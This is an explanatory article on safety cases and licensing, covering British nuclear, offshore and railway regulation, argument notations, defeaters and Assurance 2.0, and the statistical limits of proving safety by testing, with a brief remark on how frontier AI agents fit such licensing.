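# Safety cases as the basis for licensing autonomous systems

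## What is a safety case, and how can one support a licence?

Before a company can run a machine that acts without a person directing each step, such as a driverless car, a regulator has to decide whether the machine will be safe enough for the task and the place. The regulator has no accident record yet to go by, and knows the machine less well than the company does. Britain developed one way to handle this, first for nuclear reactors and later for oil platforms. The company explains why it believes the system is safe, provides the evidence, and may not operate until the regulator accepts the reasoning. The reasoning and evidence together make up a safety case. The permission to operate is a licence, which statutes also call an authorisation, approval, certificate or permit. A regulator can refuse, limit, suspend or withdraw it.

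### The definition

ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online guidance for teams that buy and maintain military equipment, gives a widely used definition of a safety case: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and it must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". It therefore holds only within the approval's operating conditions, which are the places, tasks, users and circumstances that the approval covers. For example, a safety case for flying a survey drone over an empty test range does not show that the same drone is safe over a town.

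A claim is a statement that the operator wants to establish, for example that the drone will not come down on people. The evidence is the facts and test results, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Engineers often draw all three in a diagram.

A test report records what happened in trials, but it is not a safety case. The ministry's guidance treats test results as one kind of evidence, alongside historical, analytical and judgmental material, and someone must still explain why the trials resemble the intended use. A risk assessment is closer to a safety case because it identifies the hazards (states of the system that could lead to harm) and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The guidance puts it at the core of the safety case, but the operator must also justify the controls. A safety management system is the organisation's standing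 procedures for finding, controlling and reviewing risk. Excellent procedures don't guarantee a sound design, and even a sound design can fail if the firm is careless. The guidance therefore calls for evidence, inside the safety case, that the firm follows its procedures and that the people in key posts are competent.

The ministry also distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report, which summarises the argument and evidence at one milestone, such as user trials or entry into service. The safety case should start when the system is first conceived and grow until its disposal.

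A safety case belongs to the duty holder, the person or organisation legally responsible for the system's safety. *Safety cases*, the guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes the duty holder as both the owner and the main user of the case. A contractor may write parts of it and a manager may have the title "safety case owner", but the duty holder remains legally responsible. That responsibility also covers text or analysis produced by an AI system, and ONR expects the duty holder to disclose safety-significant use of AI and check the result.

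### Goals, rules and "safe enough"

Whether an operator needs such an argument depends on how the law states its demands. A prescriptive rule lists requirements that the operator must follow, while goal-setting regulation requires the operator to show that it meets a safety goal but lets it choose how. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a paper by an official in the Australian government's offshore safety section, gives an example of each from British factory law. The Power Press Regulations of 1965 barred anyone from using a press after its tools had been set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. The Factories Act of 1961 stated that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", but did not specify which parts were dangerous or what kind of fence was adequate.

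An inspector can check the press rule against a signed record, but has to judge whether fencing is adequate. For a reactor or an oil platform, that judgement would have to cover thousands of interacting parts. The safety case is the operator's argument to the inspector that the installation is safe.

Prescription still has a respectable record. Many people credited the press regulations, together with active enforcement, with a dramatic fall in accidents, though Wilkinson doubts that anyone did the research to isolate the cause. Detailed rules work best for machines that are much alike and change slowly, because whoever writes the rules must foresee the design. In *The public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster*, Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended completely rewriting the offshore rules so that safety designs could fit the site. Mansfield (1992) expected goal-setting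 regulations to keep pace with technical innovation, as the older rules had not. But such regulations need a regulator competent enough to tell a good argument from a merely plausible one.

The contrast is less sharp in practice, because the operator in effect writes its own prescriptive rules. As Wilkinson points out, once a regulator accepts a safety case, the operator must follow the controls it described, and it commits an offence if it runs the plant in any other way.

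A safety goal must also specify how much risk is acceptable. British law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators treat as a duty to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under the test set by the Court of Appeal in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the operator must reduce a risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Suppose a shutdown valve costs £3 million and would avert harm that analysts value at £1 million. The valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the operator must fit it unless a cost three times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. There is no agreed ratio for gross disproportion, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator of workplace safety, expects operators to argue the point from the circumstances. It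 also considers some risks unacceptable whatever the benefit.

A regulator that accepts an ALARP argument accepts that some risk will remain, and accepts cost as a reason for not reducing it further. The test can still lead to expensive safety improvements. Wilkinson describes an operator that found, while preparing its safety case, that a platform from the 1970s had long stretches of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves. The operator spent about £6 million on modifications.

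### From reactors to oil platforms

British nuclear operators have needed a licence since the early 1960s. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, the year of the Nuclear Installations Act. The Act forbids anyone to run a reactor without a licence, but the duty to produce and maintain an adequate safety case comes from a standard condition that the regulator attaches to the licence.

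The idea spread to other industries mainly in response to disasters. A planned review, Lord Robens's 1972 report on health and safety at work, had already set out the principle that those who create risks must control them. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough killed 28 people, and the government's expert committee proposed that operators of dangerous plants identify and assess their own hazards. After a chemical release at Seveso in Italy in 1976, a European directive adopted much of this approach, and from 1984 British manufacturers handling dangerous substances had to write safety reports. These developments did not extend to the offshore oil industry.

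On 6 July 1988 the night shift on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental Petroleum, restarted a pump whose safety valve the day shift had removed for recertification. The day shift had closed the open pipe with a hand-tightened metal disc, but the permit recording this work was not among the papers the night crew searched. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 men died. Earlier changes to the platform made the disaster worse. When Occidental added gas processing to what had been an oil platform, the gas compressors ended up beside the control room, behind firewalls that could not withstand an explosion.

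Lord Cullen's report appeared on 12 November 1990 with 106 recommendations, all of which the government immediately accepted (Barrell, 1992). The central recommendation was that the owner or operator of every offshore installation should submit a safety case to HSE and wait for HSE to accept it. Regulations followed in 1992. According to *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* (Hudson, 1994), operating without an approved case would become an offence after November 1995.

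HSE (2020), in *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review*, estimated that a production platform with a typical life of 25 years could have needed 16 submissions under the original 1992 regulations. The 2005 revision cut that to six by making one safety case last the platform's whole life, and HSE moved staff from reading documents to inspecting platforms. Most of the operators, worker representatives and inspectors HSE surveyed thought the regime was the most effective way to control major accidents offshore, though this is the opinion of people who work within it rather than accident data.

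Safety cases can still become mere paperwork. Haddon-Cave (2017), who had led the review of a military aircraft fire that killed 14 people after a safety case missed the danger, called safety cases "invaluable" but "open to abuse" in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced shorter guidance, meant to make safety cases documents that operators use again, rather than ones they produce mainly for the regulator. Licensing is part of the cause, because an operator that needs approval has a reason to write for whoever grants it.

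### A licence, step by step

British nuclear licensing is an example of the whole sequence, which ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) sets out for applicants. ONR first examines the applicant's structure, staffing and competence, its arrangements for independent challenge, and whether it can understand the work it buys from contractors. Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, only a body corporate can hold a licence, and it cannot transfer that licence, so a company that takes over a site must apply for its own.

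The operating conditions are narrow. The licence names the company, fixes the boundary of the site and lists the installations on it. A type of installation that the licence does not cover requires a new licence.

In the nuclear scheme, the operator argues for safety in stages rather than in one safety case for a single decision. ONR can grant a licence well before construction, based on a report showing that the site is suitable, a safety case appropriate to that stage and a timetable for the rest. It then sets hold points, where work must stop until ONR gives permission. Typical hold points come before the first structural concrete, before nuclear fuel arrives, and before the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. At each one, the operator submits a safety case for that activity, so the evidence becomes more complete as the danger grows.

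An assessor independent of the developer must examine the case before the decision. In this scheme, ONR's own specialists do so, and ONR also consults the environmental regulator. Wilkinson reports that well-run installations sometimes submit poor safety cases, and poor installations submit cases that make them look better than they are, so inspectors have to compare the document with the plant. ONR's assessors then make a recommendation to the Chief Nuclear Inspector, who grants the licence or refuses it with written reasons. A refused applicant has no statutory right of appeal, but it can seek judicial review or apply again with a better safety case.

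The licence typically carries 36 standard conditions, most of them goal-setting. HSE's *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions* explains that breaching one is a criminal offence. In-service monitoring, the collection and reporting of safety data after approval, tests whether the argument still holds. ONR assigns inspectors to the site, and the operator must review its safety case periodically. Offshore safety cases need a thorough review every five years. The Ministry of Defence expects safety case reports on equipment in use to give the rate of safety-relevant events and any remedial action.

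The same reasoning applies to changes. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* defines a modification as any alteration to "buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases", so it covers changes to working methods as well as hardware. The operator handles changes under its own arrangements, but ONR can require it to get ONR's consent for those that matter most to safety. Offshore operators must also get HSE's acceptance of a material change before they make it.

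The safety case contributes least to suspension. It can give a regulator a reason to stop an operation, by showing which claim has failed, but the power to stop it must come from law. ONR can withhold consent, issue directions, vary the licence conditions at any time and revoke the licence. Refusal, the duty to report, entry for inspection and punishment also need statutory backing, whereas assessment, monitoring and amendment draw their technical content from the safety case. Wilkinson argues that the regulator's powers work mostly as a deterrent. An operator who believes the regulator will use them tends to fix problems early, and persuasion then resolves most of the remaining problems.

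The law must also settle who pays for harm. A British nuclear licensee is strictly liable for injury and damage from a nuclear occurrence, so victims need not prove fault. They can claim up to 30 years later, and the licensee must hold insurance or other approved cover. This kind of scheme combines authorisation with accountability by tying permission to operate to a named duty holder who must report, correct faults and face sanctions. The duty holder remains responsible after the regulator accepts the safety case.

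Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, fit this scheme awkwardly. Scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions, turns it into an AI agent that can act over many steps with little supervision. The developer can change the model or the scaffolding after approval, and users can give the agent tasks that the applicant did not list. There may therefore be no settled equivalent of the bounded site and named installation that a nuclear inspector licenses.

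## How does a safety argument work, and how sure can a reviewer be?

A regulator has to decide whether to believe a safety case, so a reviewer checks each step from the evidence to the conclusion, looking for one that fails. A driverless shuttle on a fixed route is simple enough to illustrate the whole process.

Suppose an operator wants to run an eight-seat shuttle on a two-mile loop between a railway station and a hospital. The top claim of its safety argument, which everything else in the argument has to support, is that the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry the public on that loop. The operating conditions are daylight, a speed of at most 15 miles per hour, and a road free of snow and ice. A supervisor in a control room can stop the shuttle by radio but cannot steer it.

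No single test could establish the top claim, so the operator splits it into one sub-claim for each hazard.

| Hazard | Sub-claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shuttle is closing on a person too fast to stop | It detects anyone in its path at 25 metres and stops within 12 | Track trials with dummies, brake tests, logs of encounters with pedestrians |
| The shuttle is outside its lane | A separate controller stops it if it strays 30 centimetres from the mapped path | Analysis of the controller's code, tests with deliberate faults |
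| A door is open while the shuttle moves | An interlock cuts the motor whenever a door is open | Circuit diagrams, inspection |
| The shuttle has broken down where traffic could hit it | Its warning lights stay on until a crew removes it | Battery tests, records of recovery drills |

The operator also has to claim that these four hazards are the only serious ones, because otherwise all four sub-claims could be true and the shuttle could still be dangerous. The operator supports this claim with the records of a workshop in which engineers, bus drivers and hospital staff went through the route looking for other hazards.

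### Drawing the argument

Engineers usually draw an argument like this as a tree, in one of two notations. The first is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), named after the three parts of a safety case. In a CAE diagram of the shuttle argument, the top claim is an oval. A rounded box below it contains the argument that the shuttle is safe if the operator has controlled every serious hazard. The sub-claims branch from that box, each with its own argument and evidence underneath.

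Engineers at the University of York developed the other notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the 1990s. Its parts are much the same, but it calls a claim a goal, the reasoning that splits a goal a strategy, and an item of evidence a solution. GSN also has a symbol for context, and the shuttle's operating conditions would normally go in one beside the top goal. This is tidy but a little risky, because context is background that nobody has to prove. "Daylight only" can stay on the diagram for years with no evidence that anything prevents the shuttle from running at dusk. A careful operator would add a sub-claim that the shuttle will not start outside its operating conditions.

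### Where the argument can break

A passenger's coat can catch in the closing doors. The interlock registers a closed door, and the shuttle pulls away with the passenger attached. Every sub-claim in the table is still true, but the list of hazards is incomplete. Aviation has had the same problem. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) traces the failures in modern aircraft accidents to software requirements that did not deal with all the hazards, and attributes none of the accidents to a failure to check software against its requirements. Its example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

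Evidence can also be sound but have little bearing on the claim it is meant to support. If the track trials used upright adult dummies, they provide little evidence of how the vehicle will respond to people in wheelchairs or on crutches, who are likely to be common on this route because it ends at a hospital.

A false assumption is harder to spot because it may be unwritten. For example, the engineers may have measured the 12-metre stopping distance on dry tarmac, but the operating conditions, which exclude ice, allow rain, which lengthens stopping distances.

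The argument from the pedestrian logs could be circular. Suppose the shuttle's software opens a log entry for a pedestrian only when the detector has found one. The log then cannot record a missed pedestrian, so 3,000 encounters without a miss are no evidence that the detector works. The operator could fix this by counting pedestrians with independent roadside cameras.

Some errors lie in how an argument splits a claim into smaller ones. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, consider a system with two redundant parts, either of which is enough to keep it safe. Proving that one part works is not enough, because nobody knows in advance which part will be working. The argument has to cover each part working alone. It must also cover both working together, because they might interfere with each other, as two brake controllers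 on the shuttle could.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Each of these faults gives a reviewer a specific reason to doubt the argument, which safety engineers call a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by the part of the argument they challenge. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a video of the shuttle failing to stop. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the log that could not record a miss. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence. For example, the shuttle stopped for every upright dummy, but that does not show it will stop for a wheelchair.

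*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that engineers have always asked themselves such questions, though often without writing them down. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, made the written record central to a method they named Assurance 2.0. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), explains that they had seen existing safety cases "floundering" on autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

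The method limits the kinds of step an argument may use. The original version allows five: making a vague claim precise, substituting one claim for another, splitting a claim into parts, calculating, and bringing in evidence. In each step, the sub-claims should logically guarantee the claim above them. Any condition that guarantee depends on goes into a separate side-claim. For the shuttle, the most important side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, observe that such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt, so a reviewer with little time would do well to check them first.

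Evidence enters in two stages. The operator first states what it measured, for example that the shuttle stopped for all the dummies in a trial. It then has to justify a second, more useful claim, that the shuttle detects anyone in its path. To judge how far the measurement supports the useful claim, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a measure due to the statistician I. J. Good:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

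Here P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a good detector would pass a trial with upright adults 99% of the time, and a detector that misses wheelchairs would pass it 90% of the time. The ratio is 1.1, so passing barely supports the claim. If the trial includes wheelchairs and the bad detector would pass only 10% of the time, the ratio rises to about 10.

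A reviewer attaches each doubt, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here", to the part of the diagram it concerns. The case then stays open until someone investigates. In the meantime, the software that supports the method treats that part as unsupported, along with every claim that rests on it, up to the top claim.

To investigate the doubt about rain, the operator tests the brakes on a wet road and finds that the shuttle needs 17 metres to stop. The defeater is now sustained, meaning confirmed, so the operator has to change the shuttle or the argument. It could reduce the speed in rain, or narrow the operating conditions to dry roads. Another reviewer may worry that low sun will blind the cameras. If the shuttle also carries a laser scanner, and trials at sunrise show no loss of detection, the operator has refuted that defeater. The operator can accept a few small doubts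 as residual risks, provided it justifies their likelihood and effect. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend keeping the resolved defeaters in the file, because the next reviewer will probably have the same worries.

With GSN, experts judge the consequences of a successful challenge, whereas the Assurance 2.0 software works them out automatically. But the software treats each step as sound unless someone has attached a defeater, so a step that three experts examined and approved can look the same as one that nobody read. A regulator would want a record of who examined each step.

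Some engineers instead use eliminative argumentation. They start from the claim that the shuttle is unsafe and try to refute every reason why it might be. Francis Bacon proposed the same procedure for scientific theories in 1620. The method may protect against confirmation bias, but it still establishes that the shuttle is safe only if the list of reasons is complete.

Finding the doubts is the hard part, and the method helps least with it. Bloomfield and colleagues compare the search to hazard analysis but leave the technique to a separate document. A reviewer can at least go through the diagram and ask whether each claim could be false, whether each item of evidence could be unreliable, and whether the conclusion of each step could fail even if its premises hold. Researchers have also tried using language models to find doubts, for instance in *CoDefeater* (2024). New doubts will keep arising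 once the system is in use, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a way to rank them by significance.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the roadside cameras now confirm 3,000 encounters in which a pedestrian was in the shuttle's path, and the shuttle stopped every time. Let p be the probability that it fails to stop in one encounter. If the encounters are independent and p is the same in all of them, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

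(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The bound for 3,000 encounters is one failure in 1,000. If the shuttle meets 200 such pedestrians a day, its perfect record is compatible with an average of one failure every five days.

The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate could be far lower. The 95% means that if p were above the bound, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the shuttle has a 95% chance of being safe.

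Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths on the road. In 2013 Americans died in road accidents at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial, the number of miles without a death that would put the bound at that rate is

n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A developer running a hundred cars day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years just to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's formula for tests with failures, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developer would need 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths.

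These times depend on the size of the fleet. Ten thousand cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks. But a company with 10,000 cars on public roads is already operating, so a regulator needs some other basis for allowing it to start.

The bound depends heavily on the two conditions in the derivation. Independence allows the probabilities to be multiplied. If the 3,000 encounters were with the same 40 nurses, who cross at the same place each morning in the same coats, the record may be worth little more than 40 trials, which would raise the bound on the failure rate to 3/40, or 7.5%. Trials from a hundred identical shuttles aren't independent either, because a software fault in one is present in all of them.

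Using a single p assumes that conditions don't change. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, warns that any software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. If the operator updates the shuttle weekly, a strict reviewer would restart the count each week, while a lenient one would want an argument that the update could not have affected braking or detection, which is itself a small safety case. Koopman adds that the death rate for human driving varies a great deal with circumstances, so a company can choose a flattering comparison. The national average includes fast roads and motorcyclists, so it would be a generous standard for a shuttle that never exceeds 15 miles per hour.

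Counting crashes instead of deaths would reduce the number of miles needed, because crashes are more common. Bishop (2016) proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply to the RAND study on the same mailing list. About a million miles would then be enough to compare driverless cars with human drivers, because seat belts and air bags will still prevent most crashes from becoming fatal. The suggestion is practical, but it also assumes that driverless cars crash in the same ways as people do. A car that crashed half as often but failed to brake for pedestrians would do well on a count of crashes but badly on a count of deaths, because seat belts and air bags don't protect pedestrians.

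For the most dangerous systems, testing would take too long even with a large fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby give a probability below one in a billion per hour as a typical target for critical failures. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, about 340,000 years for one aircraft or 340 years for a thousand. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued on similar grounds that testing alone could not establish rates this low for software.

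Redundancy may let a developer support a claim about a failure rate too low to test directly. If two controllers each fail once in 100,000 hours, which a developer can test for, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that nobody can simply assume independence. Two teams may misunderstand the same requirement, or the same fog may cause both sensors to fail.

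Engineers therefore rely on knowing how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a bomb because its core is designed to contain too little fissile material. That argument is much stronger than any calculation of the odds. The shuttle's operator can make a similar argument about speed by fitting a motor that physically cannot drive the shuttle faster than 15 miles per hour. It can't do the same for the pedestrian detector if, as is likely, engineers trained it on examples and cannot explain in detail how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby say that random testing of such components gives very low confidence. They recommend adding a simpler device, which engineers can analyse fully, to check the learned component while it runs. On the shuttle this could be a laser scanner that applies the brakes for any object within a set distance,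 whether or not the detector has recognised a person.

### Putting a number on the whole argument

The operator may conclude that the shuttle will cause one serious injury in ten million trips. The reviewer still has to ask how likely the argument behind that figure is to be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two questions in a formula:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

P is the probability that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it is not. Suppose the reviewer is 95% confident in the argument, and thinks the shuttle might injure someone once in 100,000 trips if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then about six injuries in ten million trips, which is six times the operator's figure. Most of that risk comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong.

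So it would be useful to know P. The simplest method is to assign a probability to each sub-claim and multiply. With 20 sub-claims at 95% each, confidence in the top claim is 36%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts. Twenty doubts of 5% add up to 100%, which leaves no confidence in the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby once used both calculations but no longer recommend either for general use, because they always give a large argument low confidence, however good it is.

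Other researchers proposed calculating confidence with averages or more elaborate mathematics. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, examined 12 proposals. Five used Bayesian networks, which calculate how the probability of one statement depends on others. Six used methods that keep disbelief or ignorance separate from belief, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced each proposal's example where they could, then altered it to see whether the answer remained sensible. They found counterexamples to nine proposals. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had one that was unsuitable for altering, so none of the three had passed a test.

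Some methods hid a serious weakness among many strengths. If an argument has 19 sub-claims at 95% and one at 5%, which for the shuttle could be the brakes, the average is still 90.5%. With other methods, the score depended on how finely the author divided the argument. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if the author divides the stronger one into ten parts, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence. When Graydon and Holloway tested one Bayesian method by lowering confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from about 90% to 86%.

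They also found little evidence that any of the methods worked. Most proposals offered one example with a plausible result. One team compared its formulas with the judgements of 31 master's students, but it had used the same data to set the formulas. Another asked 21 safety experts whether its method would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed, but the survey measured only their opinions.

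Bloomfield and Rushby replied in 2025 with a new method and an answer to the counterexamples. The calculation now depends on how the sub-claims are related. If two kinds of evidence independently support the same claim, the method multiplies the doubts. For example, with 95% confidence from testing and 90% from analysis of the code, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. If the sub-claims cover separate hazards, the method averages the confidence in them, weighted by each hazard's share of the risk. In both cases it then multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim. That last step deals with the hazard list, because if the sub-claims together merit 90% confidence and the list merits 0.01%, confidence in safety is 0.009%.

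On the hidden weakness, they concede that most methods, including their own, react little to one poor sub-claim among many. But in Assurance 2.0, calculation starts only after reviewers have judged every sub-claim true and resolved every defeater, so a sub-claim at 5% confidence would not reach that stage. They consider the example of dividing a sub-claim into ten contrived. Ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than the large one they replaced, so the average should not jump.

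This is a fair defence of the procedure, but it makes the number much less important. Reviewers have to catch a bad sub-claim by judgement, and if they wrongly accept one, the average will still hide it. The reply also rests on derivations and worked examples, whereas Graydon and Holloway had asked for controlled experiments or historical studies. Nobody has yet shown that high-scoring arguments lead to fewer accidents than low-scoring ones.

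Verbal and numerical estimates can both mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which contributed to its failure. They also recall that managers of the space shuttle Challenger trusted a numerical risk estimate over their engineers' worries about seals in cold weather. Most practitioners in the surveys they cite doubt that a nuanced assessment can be "reduced to a number". Bloomfield and Rushby would use numerical estimates to compare arguments, find the weakest part of an argument, and decide where more testing is worth the money. They would base the decision to accept a safety case on a check of its logic and a search for defeaters.

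## What happened when railways were licensed on safety cases?

Britain extended safety cases to its railways in 1994, while the government was breaking up British Rail, the state company that had run both the track and the trains. On 1 April, a new company called Railtrack took over the track and signals, and other companies were to run the trains. Drivers would now obey signals that a different company had placed and maintained, so someone had to check that the companies' safety arrangements were compatible.

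### Who accepted whose safety case

*The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* required an accepted safety case before anyone could run a train, run a station or open a track to traffic. Railtrack, as the "infrastructure controller", submitted its safety case to HSE. A train operator submitted its own to Railtrack, which had to accept it at least 28 days before the service began. If Railtrack refused, the operator could take its safety case to the Secretary of State.

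HSE had to be "satisfied with the case for health and safety", but Railtrack had to be satisfied only that a train operator's procedures would let Railtrack meet its own safety duties. HSE received a copy of each train operator's safety case, but the regulations did not require anyone outside the company to decide whether the whole case was convincing.

The regulations also defined a safety case as a document containing the particulars listed in their schedules. This was weaker than requiring a structured argument, because a company could supply every item without explaining why its trains would be safe. The drafters tried to keep the documents short by asking for little more detail than the assessor needed to make a decision. After acceptance, the company had to follow the procedures it had described, review them thoroughly every three years, and get any material revision accepted before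 making it. Departing from the procedures was an offence, though a company could defend itself by proving that following them would have been less safe and that it had no time to revise the document.

According to *Cullen 2 Railtrack 0*, the trade union law firm Thompsons' summary of the later public inquiry, HSE had expected Railtrack to stay in the public sector "in the medium term". The government sold it in 1996, and a commercial company was then accepting safety cases from the train operators, whose track charges provided most of its income.

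### Ladbroke Grove

On the morning of 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains driver, Michael Hodder, left Paddington station in London and passed signal SN109 at red. His train ran into the path of an express at Ladbroke Grove, and 31 people died. Railway Gazette reported from Lord Cullen's inquiry that Hodder was accelerating and believed the signal was clear. An alarm alerted the signaller that a train had passed the signal, but he did not send an emergency stop message at once. He waited to see whether the train would stop, because the eight other drivers who had run past SN109 since 1993 had all stopped in time.

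Those eight incidents were a warning about the signal. Ian Murphy, a mathematician at Glasgow University, told the inquiry that the chance of at least one train passing SN109 at red in any year was 86%, according to an extract from Cullen's first report quoted in *Ladbroke Grove account*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Murphy used the record for 1996 to 1998, which suggested an underlying rate of two such events a year. If events occur independently at that rate, the probability of a year with none is e^−2, or about 14%, which leaves 86% for one or more.

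Railtrack had an accepted safety case throughout this period. It also had many signs that drivers found the signals outside Paddington hard to read. A better-written safety case might have made the problem more prominent, but the company already had the evidence. In-service monitoring failed because this evidence did not lead the company to fix the fault.

The accident also shows how much risk an acceptable safety case can leave in place under a test such as ALARP. Automatic train protection, which brakes a train that is about to pass a red signal, would have prevented the accident and was on trial on the same route. Thames Trains decided in 1998 not to fit it, after a cost-benefit study, and Cullen concluded that the decision was "reasonable".

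Cullen's second report, published on 20 September 2001, covered how the industry managed and regulated safety. He criticised safety cases that had become long and bureaucratic, that outsiders had written for the companies, and that auditors checked mainly by following the paperwork. Haddon-Cave made similar criticisms of military safety cases eight years later. If consultants write a safety case, the managers who run the trains may never work through its reasoning. An audit that compares documents with each other can miss a signal that drivers cannot read.

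Cullen also thought it wrong for Railtrack, a commercial company, to set safety standards for other companies and assess their safety cases, Thompsons reported. Ministers immediately accepted all 74 of the report's recommendations, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*.

### The changes of 2000 and 2006

By then the government had taken the decision on train operators' safety cases away from Railtrack. Under new regulations in 2000, every railway safety case needed HSE's acceptance, so a regulator now judged the train operators directly. The regulations came before Cullen's first inquiry report, which *Health and Safety Executive*, the National Archives' catalogue entry for the inquiry's papers, dates to 19 June 2001. Railtrack's safety and standards department also became a separate body, now the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB). Maxwell, an engineer who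 worked there, attributes the separation to Ladbroke Grove. Railtrack went into administration in October 2001, and Network Rail later took over the track.

The safety case regime for the main lines lasted only until 2006. Under that year's regulations, a train operator needs a safety certificate and a track manager needs a safety authorisation. Both are licences that the regulator can revoke. To obtain one, a company has to show that it has an adequate safety management system. The regulator is the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which took over railway safety from HSE in April 2006 under an earlier name.

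European law was the main reason for the change. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) explains that a 2004 European directive required safety management systems and certificates, so that different national rules would not keep train companies out of each other's markets. In explaining the policy, the memorandum does not argue that safety cases had failed. The Cullen recommendations it mentions concern staff doing safety-critical work.

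Network Rail wanted to keep part of the old regime. It was particularly concerned about losing the requirement, under the 2000 regulations, that train operators comply with its safety case. The department replied that the directive required the companies to cooperate as equals.

The reform was also partly a domestic choice. The directive allowed exemptions for metros and light railways, so ministers could have kept safety cases for them, but they chose a version of the new system instead. They also abolished a separate scheme under which government inspectors approved new works and equipment. According to the memorandum, only the highest risks justify direct approval by a regulator, and this part of railway operations was not among them. Heritage railways, which often lacked the expertise to check new equipment themselves, opposed losing the inspectors. So the government decided that the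 regulator should approve less, but it did not publish a finding that safety cases were ineffective.

The Department for Transport's *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety)* (2016) calls the directive's requirement "similar" to the safety case regime it replaced. The two were alike in practice, because a railway safety case under the 1994 rules had largely been a description of how a company managed safety. The review also found that 71% of 56 survey respondents thought the new regulations were working well. That is a small sample for an industry with about 338 duty holders, and the respondents were giving opinions about the rules rather than data on accidents.

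### Which changes are significant?

A certificate shows that a company has sound procedures, but not that a particular new signalling system is safe. To show that a system is safe, main-line companies use the common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment, which comes from European Regulation 402/2013 and was kept by Britain after it left the European Union.

A company that wants to make a change first asks whether it could affect safety. If it could, the company uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is "significant". It has to consider how bad a credible worst-case failure would be, how new the technology is to the railway and to the company, how complex the change is, whether it could monitor the system afterwards, and whether it could go back to the old one. It also has to consider recent changes it judged not significant, because several small changes can together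 be significant. The regulation gives no scores or threshold. A company that decides a change is not significant must record its reasons, and manages the risk under its ordinary procedures.

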